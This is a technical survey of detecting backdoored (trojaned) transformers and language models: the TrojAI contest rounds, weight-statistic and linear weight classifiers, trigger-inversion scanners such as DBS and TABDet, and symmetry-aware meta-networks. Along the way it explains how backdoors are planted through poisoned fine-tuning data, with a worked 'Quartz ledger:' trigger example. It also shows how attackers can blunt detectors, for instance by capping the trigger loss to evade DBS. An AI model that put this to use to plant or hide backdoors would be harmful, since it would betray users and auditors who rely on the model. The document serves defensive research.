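# Model-Level Trojan Detection for Transformers and Large Language Models

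## Trojaned language models and what a detector is given

A trojaned language model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone planted and that a secret word, phrase or condition in the input triggers. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. Researchers use "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably. Model-level trojan detection means examining a finished model to decide whether it contains a backdoor.

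*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Khilar fine-tuned a small open language model on questions about capital cities. Asked for the capital of Peru, the model answers Lima, even when the user suggests a wrong answer such as Quito. Khilar then poisoned the training data. In 12.5% of the examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" preceded the question and the target answer was whatever the user had suggested. When the user suggests Quito, the resulting model still answers Lima to the ordinary question, but answers Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes first. Prefixes that share a word with the trigger, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", were paired with honest answers in the training data, so a single shared word is not supposed to trigger the backdoor.

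The phrase is the trigger, and the behaviour it switches on (here, repeating the user's wrong guess) is the payload. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model answers correctly. Khilar measured each on 96 prompts. A working backdoor in these models has an ASR near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. The attacker needs clean accuracy to stay the same because the owner would notice if the model became worse at its ordinary task.

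Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the phrase. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, here of 49,152 tokens. "Quartz ledger:" takes up four tokens, and there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 185,000 years. The auditor also does not know the payload, and so could enter the right phrase without recognising its effect.

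### Who needs to inspect the whole model

A developer can search the training data for suspicious examples, and an operator can screen each input as it arrives. Model-level detection is for people who received a model that they did not train and want to know whether it contains a trojan before they use it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI, explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations buy models from vendors or download them from public repositories, and have little or no view of the training data. The report describes an attack in which someone downloads a popular model from a site such as Hugging Face, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the result under a similar name.

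Most publicly known cases of trojaned models are academic demonstrations, according to Reese and colleagues, and when the programme's teams tried their detectors on models from public repositories, they identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Almost everything known about detectors therefore comes from tests on backdoors that researchers planted themselves, with triggers and payloads they chose.

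Planted backdoors come with a reliable label, but the boundary between trojaned and clean models is still less sharp than the definition suggests. A classifier that always gets one kind of input wrong may contain a backdoor, or it may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker optimises against a clean model after training, can look much like backdoors from outside the model. False alarms from such cases were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and the evaluation team tried to reduce them by building models that were as accurate and robust as possible.

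### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and weight-based detectors examine particular matrices inside them. The description here follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

The token embedding matrix, W_E, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. The model first replaces each input token with its row. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a vector at each position that every later layer adds to. A layer consists of an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward network.

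Attention carries information from one position to another. Each attention head multiplies the vector at the current position, x_i, by a query matrix W_Q, and the vector x_j at every position up to and including the current one by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of the two results, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for each position. The softmax function turns these scores into weights a_ij that sum to one. The head's output is the sum over j of a_ij x_j W_V W_O, where W_V is the value matrix and W_O is the output matrix. The query and key matrices thus determine how much weight each position gets, while the value and output matrices determine what information the head carries from it.

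The MLP computes g(x W_in) W_out at each position separately, where g is a simple non-linear function. Each column of W_in detects some pattern in x, and the matching row of W_out is the vector that the MLP adds to the stream when the pattern is present. In many recent models, two matrices, known as gate and up, take the place of W_in. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U (the output layer) turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into next-token probabilities. A text classifier has a much smaller output layer, with one score for each label.

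A matrix "reads" the residual stream if it multiplies the stream's vector directly, as W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_in do, and "writes" to it if its product goes back into the stream, as with W_O and W_out. This distinction helps weight-based detection decide where to look. Khilar's working assumption is that a model trained to react to a particular token must show an unusual change in the matrices that read that token early in the model. The payload should show up nearer the writing matrices and the output layer. This is only a rough guide, because if a neuron already responds to a trigger such as "ledger", an attacker can change what it writes without changing its reading weights.

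### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Most people who build a large language model start with a public pretrained model, called the base model, instead of training one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If W_0 is a weight matrix in the base model and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight difference ΔW = W − W_0 is the total change that fine-tuning made to that matrix.

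LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) keeps W_0 frozen and trains only a correction, ΔW = BA. If W_0 has d rows and k columns, B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The correction can have at most r independent directions, so with r = 1, every row of ΔW is a multiple of a single vector. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. A constant factor, α/r, scales the product BA.

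Low-rank adaptation at rank r trains r(n_in + n_out) numbers per matrix instead of n_in × n_out, according to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023). At rank 8 and a width of 4,096 on both sides, that is 65,536 instead of about 16.8 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB, using rank 4 and adapting only the query and value matrices.

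People share these small files, called LoRA adapters, separately from the base model, and an auditor who receives one can get ΔW without subtracting W_0. The owner can instead merge the adapter by adding BA to W_0 and distribute the sum as an ordinary model. The auditor then needs the base model to recover ΔW.

### What an auditor can compare the suspect with

A matrix of several million numbers means little by itself. Detection methods differ mainly in what they set beside it.

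In the most informative case, the auditor has a labelled reference population, which is a set of clean and trojaned models with the truth known for each. The auditor can compute features from every model and train a meta-classifier, an ordinary classifier whose inputs are models. The auditor needs no theory of what a backdoor looks like, but somebody has to build the trojaned models, and the classifier learns the backdoors they happened to plant.

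With only the base model, the auditor can compute ΔW and so remove everything the suspect inherited. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis became significantly easier for this reason when all the models in a set came from one source model. But ΔW still mixes the ordinary task (capital cities) with the backdoor ("Quartz ledger:"), and most of it concerns the task. The subtraction also requires that the auditor know the right base model and that this base be clean. A backdoor already in the base cancels out of ΔW if fine-tuning left it untouched.

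A few clean fine-tunes of the same base model help an auditor distinguish a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tunes of one base tend to change in similar directions whatever their task, and a few clean ones show how much change is normal. Khilar's method for reading a trigger out of the weights uses five clean fine-tunes and no trojaned examples. Experiments can use a stricter comparison, a clean control model fine-tuned on the same prompts as the trojaned one, trigger included, but with normal answers. If a detector also flags the control, it has picked up the unusual but harmless phrase in the training data rather than the backdoor.

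Sometimes the auditor has only the suspect model. The auditor then usually runs it and searches either for an input that produces the payload, which researchers call trigger inversion, or for the payload itself. With nothing to compare the model against, these methods rely on an assumption about backdoors. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT, a 2025 scanner, is based on the assumption that a trojaned model given the first token of its payload will produce the rest even without the trigger. The auditor must also be willing to run the suspect model.

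These situations overlap. An auditor with a labelled population and the base model can train the meta-classifier on weight differences, and someone who examines weights may still run the base model, which is trusted.

### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors give each model a suspicion score. The usual measure of a detector's performance is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores above a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5.

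Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, the trojaned model scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92. When a test set is this small, reversing the order of one pair changes the AUC by about 0.08.

To act on the scores, the auditor must choose a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean models that score above it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example catches two of the three trojaned models and wrongly flags one clean model in four. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three at the same false positive rate, but the auditor would need labelled models to know to pick 0.35, so a detector with a high AUC can still be hard to use.

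Cross-entropy is stricter because it treats each score as a probability. It is the average loss over the models, where the loss is −ln p for a trojaned model with score p and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. In the example it is 0.43, against 0.69 for a detector that always gives 0.5. Halving all seven scores leaves the AUC unchanged but raises the cross-entropy to 0.59. Confident mistakes produce large losses. For a clean model, the loss is 2.3 at a score of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and infinite at 1. TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main measure. The competing teams then spent much of their time calibrating probabilities and clipping them away from 0 and 1, and the programme eventually changed to AUC.

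Neither measure reflects how rare trojaned models may be. Roughly half of the models that TrojAI built contained trojans. In a repository of 10,000 models with ten trojaned ones, a detector that caught all ten at a false positive rate of 5% would also flag about 500 clean models, so only about one in 50 flagged models would be trojaned.

### From image classifiers to language models

Early trojan detection focused on image classifiers, and language models lack several properties that made it workable there. One is continuous input. An auditor can compute how an image classifier's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel and follow that gradient step by step towards a trigger. Tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed by tiny amounts. A search for trigger words also finds innocent words. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a sentiment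 classifier towards "positive" because it is a positive word, and argues that a detector has to exclude such tokens before searching for a trigger.

The outputs are a harder problem because a generative model has no fixed list of labels. Neural Cleanse, an early defence for image classifiers, went through the labels one at a time, reconstructing the best candidate trigger for each and comparing the results. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a generative model's output space as exponentially larger, since every additional token multiplies the number of possible replies by the size of the vocabulary. The payload also need not be a fixed string. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on generative models, includes backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, produce biased or toxic text, or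 get mathematical problems wrong. Deciding whether such a payload has appeared takes judgement. Some of these behaviours also occur without a backdoor, so the benchmark reports the attack success rate with and without the trigger.

Language models are easier to audit in one respect, because the auditor can often find the exact weights from which the suspect model started. TrojAI's evaluation team trained its early image classifiers from scratch, each from a different random seed, so the weights of any two had little in common. Its large language models were all fine-tuned from public models, because training even small ones from scratch cost too much, and fine-tuning changes weights only slightly.

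However, language models are much larger than the image models used earlier. The programme's first image round, in June 2020, had 1,200 models in 123 GB, about 0.1 GB each. Its April 2024 round on pretrained language models had 24 models in 305 GB, nearly 13 GB each. Competitors had 1,000 labelled models to learn from in the image round and twelve in the language round. Model size was not the only reason for this drop, since Reese and colleagues also cut the training sets on purpose to encourage detectors that need few examples.

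## Weight classifiers for trojaned text classifiers

Most of the evidence on whether a meta-classifier can learn to recognise trojaned text models comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, launched it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. Contracted research teams built the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the building of the test models and ran the contests, which the programme called rounds.

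Before it turned to generative models, TrojAI held six rounds on text, with 6,882 models in all. They covered three tasks. A sentiment model decides whether a review is positive or negative. A named-entity model labels the words in a sentence that belong to the name of a person, place or organisation. A question-answering model marks where in a passage the answer to a question begins and ends. Reese and colleagues give the number of models in each round:

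| Round | Date | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | March 2021 | Sentiment | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| 6 | April 2021 | Sentiment | 48 | 480 | 480 |
| 7 | May 2021 | Named entities | 192 | 384 | 384 |
| 8 | September 2021 | Question answering | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| 9 | January 2022 | All three | 210 | 420 | 420 |
| 15 | August 2023 | Question answering | 120 | 240 | none |

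Round 9, the mixed round, combined each of the three tasks with each of three architectures (RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA). All three architectures are encoders, transformers that read a whole text at once instead of generating it token by token. Half of the 210 training models contained a backdoor (NIST, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, 2022). NIST made the models in this round and in round 15 by fine-tuning standard public encoders on their tasks (Huster, Lin and colleagues, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, 2024).

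To make a trojaned model, the evaluators inserted a word or short phrase into some of the training texts and changed the labels of those texts. Reese and colleagues note that random words seldom trigger the backdoor by accident because they rarely appear in ordinary text, but readers are likely to notice them. A common idiom is harder to notice, but a user may type it and trigger the backdoor by accident. After round 5, the evaluators had 15,464 models left over that either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus.

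NIST published the training models with their labels and kept the test and holdout models on its own servers. Each team submitted its detector and the software it needed as a single file. NIST ran the file on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no network connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A team could submit again roughly every twelve hours, so it could raise its score by trial and error without having a better detector. The evaluators used the holdout models to measure how much of a score came from this overfitting.

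### Statistics of the weights

The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), one of the contracted teams, summarized each model with statistics of its weights. For every weight matrix, the detector computes the minimum, maximum, mean, median, standard deviation, skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) of the entries. It also computes several norms, which measure the overall size of a matrix, such as the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

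Other features come from the matrix's singular values. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, and each singular value gives the strength of one of them. One feature, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with singular values 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. If the values are 2, 2 and 2, the stable rank is 3.

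A classifier made of decision trees then learns from the labelled models. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the largest singular value in a certain layer exceeds 12. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees, each grown on a different sample of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones. ICSI's detector reached an AUC of 0.95 on round 15. It took 2,974 seconds in total, or about 12 seconds per model if that figure covers the 240 test models, and did not run the models on any text.

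It is less clear why such statistics work. Huster and colleagues found that the average norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped almost completely among TrojAI's image classifiers from September 2022, even though one might expect a trojaned model to need larger norms to react strongly to a small trigger. A threshold on the average did no better than guessing. A random forest that received a separate norm for each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix) classified about 64% of held-out models correctly, so the norms do carry some information about backdoors.

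### A linear classifier over individual weights

Huster and colleagues treat every weight as a feature and test whether a linear classifier can separate clean models from trojaned ones. This preserves the position of each weight, which summary statistics discard. The approach only makes sense if a weight at a given position plays a comparable role in every model, so they train one classifier per architecture and leave out tensors whose size varies between models, such as the output layer.

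The method starts with a reference model, the public encoder from which NIST fine-tuned all the models of that architecture. For each tensor T_j of a model, the detector subtracts the matching reference tensor and divides the result by its standard deviation:

x_j = (T_j − T_j^ref) / sd(T_j − T_j^ref)

It then picks the 25 most informative tensors. It repeatedly splits the labelled models into training and validation sets, fits a small classifier to each tensor alone, and ranks the tensors by their average validation AUC. Without this step, the largest tensors would crowd out smaller ones that may be more informative. For example, an embedding matrix may have 20 million weights and a normalisation layer only 64.

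Within the 25 tensors, the detector scores each weight by how well it separates the labelled models by itself. The score of weight k is

σ_k = |AUC_k − 0.5|

where AUC_k is the AUC of a classifier that sees only that weight. Taking the distance from 0.5 lets a weight count whether it tends to be higher or lower in trojaned models. The detector keeps the 1,000 weights with the highest scores and feeds them to a logistic regression, which gives model i the probability

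p_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x_i + b)))

of being trojaned. Here x_i is the list of 1,000 values for that model, and the vector w and the number b are what the regression learns. It chooses them to minimise the cross-entropy over the labelled models. A penalty on large values of w limits overfitting. The detector sets its strength by cross-validation, with 30 trials that each hold out a tenth of the models.

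Overfitting is a serious danger here. Round 15 had 120 training models in three architectures, about 40 for each classifier. Suppose an architecture has 20 clean and 20 trojaned models, and the 25 tensors contain 20 million weights that carry no information. About a thousand of those weights would still have an AUC above 0.85 or below 0.15 on the 40 models by chance. The top 1,000 weights will therefore always appear to separate the training models well, and testing whether the signal is real requires models that were not used to select the weights.

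On round 15's hidden test models, the linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.97 and a cross-entropy of 0.25, while the best rival on the leaderboard had an AUC of 0.99. The linear classifier's AUC fell to 0.91 without tensor selection and to 0.90 without reference subtraction. Sorting the weights within each tensor, a way to ignore the order of neurons, lowered it to 0.81, since models with a common starting point already have their neurons in the same order.

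### Why subtracting the pretrained model helps

It isn't obvious that subtraction should help a linear classifier at all. Every model of an architecture has the same reference, so subtracting it moves all the models by the same amount in the same direction. For any w,

w · (T − T^ref) + b = w · T + (b − w · T^ref)

and a classifier on the raw weights can reach exactly the same decisions by choosing a different b. Huster and colleagues make this point themselves, and report that the benefit appears mainly in combination with normalisation.

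Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, which suggests an explanation. Suppose the entries of a pretrained matrix have a standard deviation of 0.05, and fine-tuning changes them by about 0.0005 in one model and by 0.002 in another that trained for longer. Dividing each model's raw weights by their standard deviation divides both by almost exactly 0.05, so the second model's change is still four times as large. If the pretrained weights are subtracted first, each model's change is divided by its own size, and the classifier compares only the pattern of the changes. Training length and learning rate can affect the size of the change whether or not a model has a backdoor, so removing that variation should make the pattern easier to detect.

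The other rounds fit this account. Subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 on one round of object detectors and from 0.97 to 0.99 on a round of image classifiers. NIST had fine-tuned the models in both rounds from shared models. Subtraction did not change the results on two rounds of reinforcement-learning agents, which started from random weights and so had no common reference.

### Too few models for each classifier

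The mixed round was much harder for this approach. It required nine classifiers, one for each combination of task and architecture, and each had only about 23 training models. Huster and colleagues found that the method generally needs about 50. Some of the classifiers still worked, but many did poorly.

To test whether the small training set caused the poor results, Huster and colleagues added the round's test models, which NIST had since released, to the training set and scored the classifiers on the holdout models. Every classifier then reached an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. Each classifier had about 70 training models, by the counts in the final report. The extra data helped, but the results were still not close to those of round 15. Question answering was the hardest task, and on it the detector did worse on RoBERTa than on the smaller DistilBERT and ELECTRA models.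 Huster and colleagues link this to spare capacity, which makes a backdoor harder to detect.

SRI International, another of the contracted teams, tried to pool models of different shapes. Its detector describes each layer with 100-bin histograms of the layer's weights and eigenvalues (numbers closely related to the singular values). A neural network then processes every layer in the same way and averages over them, so the result doesn't depend on the number or order of the layers. SRI hoped that a network trained this way would carry over to architectures it had not seen.

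On the mixed round, this detector scored an AUC of 0.77. It matches the linear classifier's average only by coincidence, because SRI's score comes from a leaderboard submission, while the linear classifier could learn from the test models. Reese and colleagues suggest that the histograms seldom led the leaderboards because ignoring the order of the layers may discard important information, and because a histogram may be too coarse to capture the signs of a backdoor.

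A classifier trained on one population can also fail when the suspect model comes from another. In round 13, which used object detectors, the training and test models differed in their triggers and in other respects, and the linear classifier's AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Only one team exceeded 0.8, with a form of trigger inversion that reached 0.93. But Huster and colleagues also trained their detector on small image models with one kind of trigger and tested it on models with another, and with sorted weights it scored between 0.83 and 1.00. They varied only the trigger, however, and kept the task and architecture fixed.

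### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion depends much less on a population of models, because it searches for the trigger in the suspect model itself. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, especially as the models grew. On text, though, it needs a way to use gradients to search over discrete words.

PICCOLO, a scanner published in 2022 by a group led from Purdue University, converts the suspect model into an equivalent form so that gradients can be computed with respect to the choice of words. It then searches for a probability distribution over words that pushes clean texts towards a target label. Some harmless words do this too, so PICCOLO also uses word discriminativity analysis, which tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the likely trigger words. The group reported detection accuracy of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.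 *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (Lyu, Lin et al., 2024) later tested PICCOLO on models from the mixed round and reported an AUC of 0.87 on sentiment and 0.72 on named entities. It gave no result for question answering, which PICCOLO's original experiments did not cover.

Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS), from much the same group, handles the discreteness of words differently. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, represent each position of the unknown trigger as a blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, with weights that add up to one. The weight of token j is

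α_j = exp(w_j/λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k/λ)

where the search adjusts the numbers w and λ is a temperature. The blend can change gradually, so gradient descent can look for one that makes the model give a chosen label to 20 clean samples. A blend of many tokens may fool the model without being anything a person could type, however, and this is where the temperature comes in. With three tokens and w = (2, 1, 0), a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.2 they are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005, which is nearly a single token.

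DBS starts at a high temperature, because a search that starts low gets stuck on tokens that have little effect. It halves the temperature whenever the loss falls below a set bound. If the loss stays above the bound, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to w so that the search can escape. A real trigger has a very low loss at every temperature, so a high loss shows that the search has gone the wrong way. DBS accepts a result only when each position has settled on one token and the loss is low. It repeats the search for each possible target label and calls the model trojaned if the lowest loss is under a threshold.

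Shen and colleagues set that threshold using a quarter of each round's training models, or 12 models in round 6. DBS then classified 95% of the test models correctly in round 6 (sentiment), 92% in round 7 (named entities) and 91% in round 8 (question answering). These accuracies cannot be compared directly with the weight classifiers' AUCs. Scanning took about 200 seconds for a sentiment model and 530 to 600 seconds for the others, many times longer than ICSI's weight statistics took, although the hardware may have differed.

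DBS also worked on some backdoors whose trigger is not a fixed phrase. Shen and colleagues report accuracies of 0.95 against an attack that uses a particular sentence structure and 1.00 against one that replaces words with synonyms, each on 20 trojaned and 20 clean models. Accuracy fell to 0.875 on a third attack, SOS, which trains the model not to respond to only part of the trigger phrase and so leaves the search fewer partly correct triggers to build on. The SOS result used a threshold of 1, compared with 0.3 for the other two, and an auditor who did not know which attack to expect would not know which threshold to use.

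An attacker can also target the assumption that a trigger has a very low loss. Shen and colleagues trained models in which the loss on triggered inputs stopped counting once it dropped below a chosen level. At a level of 0.5, DBS still classified 80% to 85% of models correctly. At a level of 1, it classified only 55% to 65% correctly, but the attack success rate fell to between 43% and 53%. In these tests, an attacker could hide the backdoor from DBS only by making the backdoor fail about half the time.

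### One classifier for three tasks

Weight classifiers need many labelled models of the same architecture, while trigger inversion has to start almost from scratch on every suspect model. TABDet, built by Lyu and colleagues, avoids both problems by training a meta-classifier on the models' outputs. The weights of a RoBERTa sentiment model and an ELECTRA question-answering model have no shared coordinates to compare, but both models produce scores, and a backdoor distorts those scores in a similar way, by making the model very confident in a wrong answer when the trigger appears.

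TABDet has no access to the trigger, so it tries 62,599 five-word phrases from the Google Books corpus. It inserts each phrase near the front and near the rear of eight clean texts, because the backdoors in some named-entity models respond only to triggers in one half of the sentence. This takes 16 runs per phrase, or about a million for each suspect model. The phrases almost never include the whole trigger, but a fragment can be enough to activate the backdoor. When Lyu and colleagues gave trojaned sentiment models two words from a longer trigger, accuracy on the affected label fell from 0.97 to 0.20. The full trigger lowered it to 0.02.

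The outputs of the three tasks have different sizes, with 32 numbers per phrase for a sentiment model, 96 for question answering and 228 for named entities. TABDet converts each model's outputs into a table of the same fixed size. For each output number, it sorts the values for all 62,599 phrases and keeps those at chosen ranks (quantiles), mostly near the two extremes, where the few phrases that partly match a trigger should show up. It adds a histogram of the same values, then takes quantiles again across the output numbers. A small neural network classifies the model from this table.

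Lyu and colleagues trained TABDet on the 210 training models of the mixed round and tested it on 210 of the test models. Its AUC was 0.94 overall, with 0.98 for sentiment, 0.93 for question answering and 0.86 for named entities. The linear weight classifier, trained on the same models, had only about 23 examples for each combination of task and architecture. Pooling the tasks probably accounts for only a small part of TABDet's advantage, because TABDet scored 0.92, 0.92 and 0.85 when trained separately for each task. The only large gain from pooling, on sentiment, comes from a test of 68 models. The choice of summary mattered far more than pooling. The overall AUC was 0.59 with plain averages in place of the quantiles, and 0.61 with maximum values. The phrases mattered too, since a set of 24,267 two-word phrases gave an overall AUC of 0.81.

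The training and test models came from the same round and had the same kinds of trigger, so these results do not show how well TABDet would work on models as different as those in round 13. Lyu and colleagues also tested it on two attacks that alter a model's embeddings or weights more directly, and it caught 10 of 11 trojaned sentiment models with no false alarms among nine clean ones. They say it cannot detect backdoors whose trigger is a style of writing, because no inserted phrase resembles the trigger.

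## Neural networks that read weights and ignore neuron order

The linear weight classifier works only if each position in a matrix plays a similar role in every model. Separately trained models usually don't meet this condition, because a network can compute the same function with its weights in many different arrangements. A weight symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves this function unchanged. An auditor can build a meta-classifier that ignores the arrangement, or put the models' weights in a common arrangement before comparing them.

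### The symmetries of a transformer

The order of the neurons in an MLP does not affect its output. Suppose an MLP with activation function g has two neurons, one with reading weights (1, 2) and writing weights (3, 0), the other with reading weights (0, 1) and writing weights (1, 1). For an input x, the MLP adds g(x · (1, 2)) (3, 0) and g(x · (0, 1)) (1, 1) to the residual stream. Swapping the two columns of W_in and the two rows of W_out only changes the order in which these vectors are added. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! equivalent arrangements, a number with 2,568 digits. If g is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's reading weights and halving its writing weights also leaves the output unchanged.

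Attention heads can change places too, because the layer adds up their outputs. Within a head, the attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M,

(W_Q Mᵀ)(W_K M⁻¹)ᵀ = W_Q Mᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

so an attacker can multiply the two matrices by Mᵀ and M⁻¹ without changing any score. In the same way, W_V N and N⁻¹ W_O have the product W_V W_O for any invertible N. If each head works in 128 dimensions, M and N each contain 16,384 numbers that the attacker can choose almost freely. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that an attention block of this basic kind has no other symmetries, provided that its matrices have full rank and no two heads share the same W_Q W_Kᵀ.

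Most current language models restrict M much more tightly because they use rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of each query and key vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score between positions m and n then contains the product W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where the rotation R depends on m − n. Mᵀ and (M⁻¹)ᵀ sit on either side of R, so they cancel only if M commutes with every such rotation. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that the only matrices left are those that rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. M therefore has one free number per dimension of the head, so a 128-dimensional head has 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) confirms this count.

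The encoding does not act on the value and output matrices, so N remains unrestricted. However, *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that in many recent models several query heads share one set of keys and values, so all the heads in such a group must use the same change of value coordinates.

*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) shows another symmetry, which involves the whole model. A single orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) can change the coordinates of the residual stream, provided that the embeddings and every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream change with it.

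LoRA adapters have a similar symmetry. For any invertible r × r matrix R, (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA, so two adapters with different factors can make the same change to the base model. At rank 1, for example, doubling B and halving A leaves BA unchanged.

### From thirteen coefficients to four

A meta-classifier that ignores order needs far fewer coefficients than one that does not, which matters when the auditor has only a few dozen labelled models. Reese and colleagues illustrate this with a derivation by SRI. Take a function of three inputs and keep its terms up to second order:

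f = a + Σ b_i x_i + Σ c_ij x_i x_j

There is one coefficient a, three b_i and nine c_ij, which makes 13. Now require that f stay the same however the inputs change places. Swapping x_0 and x_1 can leave f unchanged for every input only if b_0 = b_1, and the other swaps make all three b_i equal to a single number b. The diagonal coefficients c_00, c_11 and c_22 must likewise share one value, c_0, and the six off-diagonal ones another, c_1. Four coefficients remain, and the function becomes

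f = a + b Σ x_i + (c_0 − c_1) Σ x_i² + c_1 (Σ x_i)²

For the inputs 1, 2 and 3 in any order, the sum is 6 and the sum of squares is 14, and f depends only on these two values. With 1,000 inputs, the unrestricted function has 1,001,001 coefficients, while the symmetric one still has four. The symmetric function also takes much less computation, since it needs two sums instead of a million products.

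Third-order and higher terms add more coefficients, and real detectors use neural networks rather than polynomials. DeepSets, a standard design for unordered inputs, applies the same learned function φ to every element, adds up the results and passes the total to a second learned function ρ. If φ(x) = (x, x²), the total consists of the two sums above. SRI's histogram detector treats a model's layers this way.

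A weight matrix is harder because its rows and columns can change order independently. Treating all its entries as one unordered set ignores both orders but loses too much information. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) has the same entries, and so the same histogram, as the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). But no reordering of rows and columns turns one into the other, and they compute different functions. The first has singular values 1 and 1, while the second has about 1.41 and 0.

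SRI's answer was a network of einsum pooling layers. Einsum is the name that numerical software gives to an operation that multiplies arrays together and sums over chosen indices. Each entry of the weight matrix carries a list of numbers, called channels. A layer mixes the channels with a learned linear map, applies a fixed set of pooling operations, and mixes the results with another learned map. The pooling operations keep an entry as it is, replace it with the mean of its row or of its column, multiply two of its channels together, or compute

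Y_ad = Σ_b Σ_c X_ab X_cb X_cd

Reordering the rows or columns of X reorders Y in the same way. After several layers, the network averages over rows, columns and model layers, so the result doesn't depend on their order.

In matrix notation, the last operation is X Xᵀ X, which keeps the singular directions of X and cubes its singular values, so singular values of 3 and 1 become 27 and 1. Multiplying the result entry by entry with X and summing gives the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. The network can therefore learn the same kind of statistics that ICSI's detector computes with fixed formulas, as well as others that nobody has thought of.

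### Evidence from trojaned models

SRI tested the network on raw weights in only one TrojAI round, in December 2022, where the models classified PDF files as malware or harmless. These models have a few small linear layers. The network scored an AUC of 0.80, against 0.67 for SRI's own histogram detector. Reese and colleagues take this as a sign that learned features can outperform some hand-designed ones. But ICSI's weight statistics, which are also hand-designed, reached 0.99 on the same round.

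Symmetric networks gained more from gradient data than from raw weights. SRI also computed the gradient with respect to the weights on a set of triggered inputs, summarised it with histograms, and fed these to a network that ignores the order of both the layers and the inputs. This raised the AUC from 0.67 to 0.91 on the PDF models, and from 0.68 to 0.90 on a round of image classifiers. On the object detectors of round 13, it scored only 0.51, possibly because the triggered inputs did not activate the backdoors. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would also have difficulty finding inputs that activate the backdoor.

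SRI did not try the raw-weight network on larger models because of its memory use. Ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, 10 million weights in all, did not fit in the 24 GB of a graphics processor. The network needs more than 2,400 bytes per weight because it holds many channels for every entry at every stage. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 17 TB, the memory of some 210 processors with 80 GB each. The model's own weights occupy 14 GB at two bytes each.

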